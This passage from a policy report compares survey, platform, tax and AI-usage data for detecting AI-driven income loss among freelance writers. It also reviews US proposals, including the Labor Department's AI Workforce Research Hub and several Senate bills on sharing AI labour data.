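|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI | −8% | −3% | −5 points |
| Firms that did not | −4% | −2% | −2 points |

The gap is 3 points larger at firms that adopted AI, so the estimated effect is a loss of 3 percent of exposed jobs. High interest rates do not change the gap if they hurt adopters' exposed and other staff equally. Offshoring cancels out if it affects exposed jobs equally at all firms. The estimate would still be wrong if the firms that bought AI also opened more offices abroad. Revelio's worker profiles include locations, so researchers using the Ramp and Revelio data could check whether adopters added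 similar jobs overseas. But the method also cancels out any harm that AI does equally to exposed workers at all firms, so it could underestimate the total harm.

An experiment would deal with more of these problems. An AI company could offer a large discount to randomly chosen small firms, and researchers could compare all the firms offered it with those that were not. Because chance decides who gets the offer, interest rates and plans to offshore should be similar in both groups. The experiment would need to be large. If the discount led an extra 20 percent of firms to adopt AI, and those firms cut freelance spending by 20 percent, average spending would differ by only 4 percent between the groups. Freelance spending varies a lot between firms. If its standard deviation were as large as its average, the study would need roughly 10,000 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting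 the difference.

Freelance platforms offer an easier test because clients can change their orders within weeks and AI became able to do different tasks at different times. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu linked falls in image work to image generators, and falls in writing and coding work to ChatGPT. Higher interest rates would not normally reduce orders for logos after image generators launched and orders for articles after ChatGPT launched. The test is becoming harder to repeat because new models arrive often and improve at many tasks together, which leaves few kinds of unaffected computer work for comparison.

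## The four sources compared on one example

Suppose 160,000 Americans work mainly as freelance writers, about 0.1 percent of all workers, and earn an average of $40,000 a year. During 2027 many of their clients switch to AI. By December a fifth of the writers have left the trade, and the 128,000 who remain are earning at an average rate of $25,000 a year. The group's combined income from writing has halved, from $6.4 billion a year to $3.2 billion. The average for those still writing has fallen by only 37.5 percent, so a source that ignores people who leave would understate the loss.

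### What the official surveys would show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 48,000 people to answer its July 2026 questions on contingent work. If all the respondents in a survey of that size were workers, about 48 of them would be freelance writers before the loss and about 38 afterwards. The variance of a small count like this is roughly equal to the count itself, so the standard error of the difference is:

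$$\sqrt{48 + 38} \approx 9$$

The fall of 10 is barely larger than its standard error. Even if nothing had happened to writers, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in seven.

If all 32,000 people who left writing became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 0.02 percentage points. That is a ninth of the 0.18-point rise that now takes two months to become statistically significant. Official figures on weekly unemployment claims are published faster, but most of the writers wouldn't qualify for unemployment insurance. The payroll survey never counted the writers, so it would show no loss, and it would show a gain if they found ordinary jobs.

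The Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which asks about occupation and income every year, is much larger and could detect the fall. If it reached 1 percent of workers, it would include about 1,600 freelance writers before the loss and 1,280 afterwards, a fall six times its standard error. However, it asks about income over the previous 12 months, so a writer interviewed in December 2027 would report a total that included her good months early in the year. The 2028 interviews would be the first to show most of the lost income, and their results would probably come out in late 2029.

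### What the other sources would show

Suppose 5 percent of the writers' income, or $320 million a year, comes through Upwork and Fiverr. The companies' internal records would show within weeks that writing orders were falling. Their published results would show this much less clearly, because a loss of $160 million is only about 3 percent of the $5 billion that clients spend on the two platforms each year, and growth in video editing could easily hide it. Some writers who lost private clients might also join a platform to look for new ones, so the number of writers on the platform could rise while their total income fell.

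A payment company such as Ramp could also detect the change within weeks, and check whether the firms that cut their freelance spending had started paying for AI. But it might not know that the freelance payments were for writing, and its customers aren't typical of all firms.

Businesses would send most of their contractor forms for 2027 to the IRS early in 2028. Beech estimates that tax data take one to two years to become ready for research, so studies might not appear until 2029. The data would show lower payments, except those below the new reporting threshold, but would not identify the recipients as writers. Even if all 32,000 leavers disappeared from the forms, the number of contractors would fall by less than 0.3 percent. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that some AI developers and economists warn of large effects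 on work within one to five years, in which case tax data could easily arrive too late.

Usage logs would record the work that moved to AI, but it would be a tiny part of all usage. If the writers charged $200 per piece, they wrote 32 million pieces a year. Suppose AI takes over 16 million of these, at ten messages each. That comes to 160 million messages a year. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University's summary, so a year of replaced writing would equal about an hour and a half of its traffic. The share of messages about writing would hardly change. An AI company could count requests for product descriptions separately, but it would not know which of them replaced a freelancer.

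### Scores on the five tests

The table rates each source on how well it would detect the writers' loss and link it to AI.

| Test | Official surveys | Platform and payment data | Tax records | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Fair: most writers, but not rate cuts in the monthly figures | Poor: a small part of writers' income | Fair: most payments from businesses, but no occupations | Poor: tasks, not lost clients |
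| Speed | Good for monthly totals, poor for income | Good inside the company, fair in public | Poor | Good inside the company, fair in public |
| Precision | Poor in the monthly survey, good in the largest annual one | Good for the platform's own orders | Good, if researchers can identify the writers | Fair: exact counts, uncertain categories |
| Attribution to AI | Poor | Fair: some records include the same firm's AI spending | Poor | Fair: AI use is certain, its effect on jobs is not |
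| Independence | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a source's speed can't make up for missing the workers who lose income. A platform's records of each type of work would probably give the best early warning about the writers, even though they cover so little of the writers' income. This assumes that clients treat the writers they hire online much as they treat other freelance writers.

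Usage logs are the weakest of the four sources for this purpose. They would be more useful for predicting which work AI might affect next, if their predictive value were established.

### A loss ten times larger

Now suppose the same thing happens to 1.6 million freelancers, including translators, illustrators and programmers. The survey of 48,000 workers would include about 480 of them before the loss and 384 afterwards. The fall of 96 is more than three times its standard error of 29, so it would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

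If people left at a steady rate during 2027, the fall would reach twice its standard error in August, when the count had dropped to about 420. By then 200,000 people would have left these trades, and the group's income would have fallen by almost a third. Researchers would also need to have chosen this group in advance, because if they tested 100 groups in which nothing had changed, two or three would show a fall that large by chance.

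The national figures would still be hard to interpret. The unemployment rate would rise by about 0.19 percentage points if all 320,000 leavers became unemployed, and by half as much if half of them found other work or retired. The group would have lost $32 billion in yearly income, which would lower the labour share by only about 0.1 percentage points, even if the share were measured perfectly.

The household survey can detect a loss that affects 1 percent of workers, provided enough of them leave their trade. If all 1.6 million stayed in it at half their old rates, the monthly survey would miss the same $32 billion loss.

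### Combining the sources

Combining sources helps most when different things cause their errors. In the earlier example of 100 kinds of work, an indicator fell in 8 kinds that AI was replacing and in 18 that AI was not. Suppose the indicator is freelance spending, and researchers also check whether the clients who cut their spending had begun paying for AI. If 7 of the 8 true warnings and 6 of the 18 false ones pass this check, false alarms drop from 69 percent of warnings to 46 percent. Checking job advertisements instead would probably remove fewer false alarms, because a recession reduces both advertisements and freelance spending.

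A platform could identify which of the writers' clients had stopped ordering text, and a payment company could show which of those clients had bought AI. Researchers would then need to find out whether the writers had lost income overall or just moved to private clients. The Census Bureau could help by matching people who described themselves as freelance writers in the American Community Survey to their tax records. With 1,600 writers, including those who later left writing, the matched data should show how much writing income they lost in total and how much of it they replaced with other work.

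Matching would be slow, but it could show whether the faster source is reliable. If platform spending on writing had halved in an earlier year and the matched incomes had fallen by about as much, researchers could take the next fall in platform spending more seriously without waiting for tax data. Beech warns that official sources are difficult to match person by person because they use different methods.

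### The AI Workforce Research Hub

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigned the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would combine public and private data on AI and jobs. The department said in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that it planned to launch the Hub in January. In April 2026, its chief innovation officer told FedScoop that the data portal would go public in "the coming months". It does not appear to have launched by early December.

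The department has meanwhile made agreements with companies. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are sharing data. Keith Sonderling, the acting Labor Secretary, told Axios that the government "does not have the data" and promised to make the findings public.

The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners. Several could help in the writers' case, including Ramp and the payroll company Deel, which also handles payments to contractors. But Upwork, Fiverr, Anthropic and ADP are not on the list. The page does not say what data each partner will provide, how often, or whether a partner can stop providing it.

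Voluntary sharing can also bias the results. Suppose there are ten platforms of equal size, and orders for writing are up 10 percent at five of them and down 30 percent at the other five. If only the growing ones share their data, the Hub would report 10 percent growth when orders across all ten had fallen by 10 percent.

### The Workforce Transparency Act

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in April, would create a formal channel through which AI companies and their large customers could report how much people use AI for broad activities such as writing, coding and translation, broken down by place and age group. The Labor Department would publish the combined figures in a public database and report to Congress each year. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Mark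 Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026).

Their support is unsurprising, since the bill requires very little of them. Taking part is voluntary, and federal agencies may not treat a company worse for declining. Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old, so the figures would come out later than those from the monthly surveys.

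The bill protects privacy by banning data about particular people, employers or customers, and anything a company's contracts forbid it to disclose. These precautions are sensible because a firm's requests to an AI model can reveal its plans. But they would also stop statisticians from checking whether a retailer that started using AI had stopped paying freelancers.

Published figures could not identify which company supplied which data, and this could create false trends. Suppose one company reports 10 million conversations, of which 4 percent are about programming. The next year a second company joins with 5 million, of which 32 percent are about programming. The published share rises from 4 to about 13 percent, even though no user has changed what they do. The department could avoid this by also publishing a series for companies that reported in both years. But if only one company had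 reported in both years, that series would reveal its data.

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. One of its smaller provisions would set up a working group on publishing labour statistics that combine age and occupation. This might be more useful than the usage data, because researchers need such statistics to follow young workers in exposed jobs.

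### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* is broader. It would write the Hub into law, set up another voluntary data-sharing programme, and require the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to add or improve AI questions in five surveys, including the household survey. The new questions would cover how often people use AI and what kind they use, which would help separate heavy users from firms that barely use it.

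The Census Bureau would also have to publish figures on how workers move between occupations, for at least 15 occupations that matter for understanding AI. If the 15 included writers, the figures could show whether people who left became teachers or delivery drivers, but they would miss freelancers if the Bureau relied on payroll and wage records. The first figures would be due 18 months after the bill became law. If the Bureau judged the project impractical or too expensive, it could publish a report on the obstacles instead.

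Employers would have to state in mass layoff notices whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate the share of job losses it caused. These notices would still leave out freelancers.

The bill gives companies stronger assurances than an informal agreement might, because the government could use their data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. But the companies would still hand over anonymised data, which would be hard to match with records of hiring or freelance spending.

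The bill's bigger weakness is funding. It authorises $7 million for data sharing over five fiscal years, but no new money for the Hub, the figures on job moves or the survey questions. By comparison, the Bureau's plan to modernise the household survey would cost about $60 million a year. Adding questions wouldn't increase the number of writers in the sample, though it takes relatively little of people's time. The Bureau estimated that its 2026 supplement would take three minutes per person, or 2,400 hours in total.

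Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law, but the Bureau can make some changes without it. FedScoop reports that the Bureau plans to launch a survey in January 2027 on the public's adoption of AI and the time people spend using it.

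### Fuller wage records

At the July hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, asked Congress to add occupations to the wage records that employers file. She also asked for a timely measure of new one-person businesses. Beech reports that a growing number of states already collect extra details such as job titles, hours and work locations, but there is no national requirement.

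If the records included occupations and hours, researchers could measure a fall in the hiring of junior copywriters using data on nearly all employees instead of a small sample. The Census Bureau's linked version of these records appears after four to six months.

Reporting the extra detail would take employers time each quarter, especially small firms without payroll software, and firms might use different titles for the same job. The records would also be more sensitive, because in a small town an occupation, an employer and a salary could be enough to identify someone. The Census Bureau already handles linked records under strict confidentiality rules, so this risk seems manageable if researchers publish only totals.

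Even with these details, a writer who became a teaching assistant would appear only as a new employee, with no record of her previous work. Palagashvili's measure of new businesses would not show this either, because it could rise when people find good opportunities or when they lose their jobs.

### Making companies share data

Congress could require companies to report how AI affects jobs instead of asking them to volunteer the information. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make listed companies and federal agencies report layoffs, hiring, unfilled roles and retraining linked to AI (National Law Review, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). They would have to report every quarter (TechRadar, *New US Senate bill calls for agencies and companies to be forced*). The bill does not appear to have passed.

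A legal duty to report would stop companies from withholding bad news, but they would still have to judge which changes AI had caused, as they do with layoff announcements. The bill's categories concern employees, so a retailer that replaced all its freelance writers might have nothing to report.

A better rule for the writers' case would have companies report facts they already record. Large freelance platforms could report each quarter how much clients spent on each type of work and how many freelancers they paid. AI companies could report how often people use their models for a fixed list of tasks. Neither group would have to judge whether AI had caused a job loss. The extra cost for a large platform should be modest. Platforms already sort work into categories, and those with sellers in the European Union have to report each seller's quarterly earnings there. Congress could exempt small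 platforms.

These reports would contain no names, so the risk to freelancers' privacy would be low. The companies would have a stronger objection because figures for each type of work would show rivals and investors where a business was weak. Publishing only industry totals might not solve this. If Upwork and Fiverr were the only platforms large enough to report, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. The government could delay publication until the figures were less valuable to competitors, but then the public would get the warning later.
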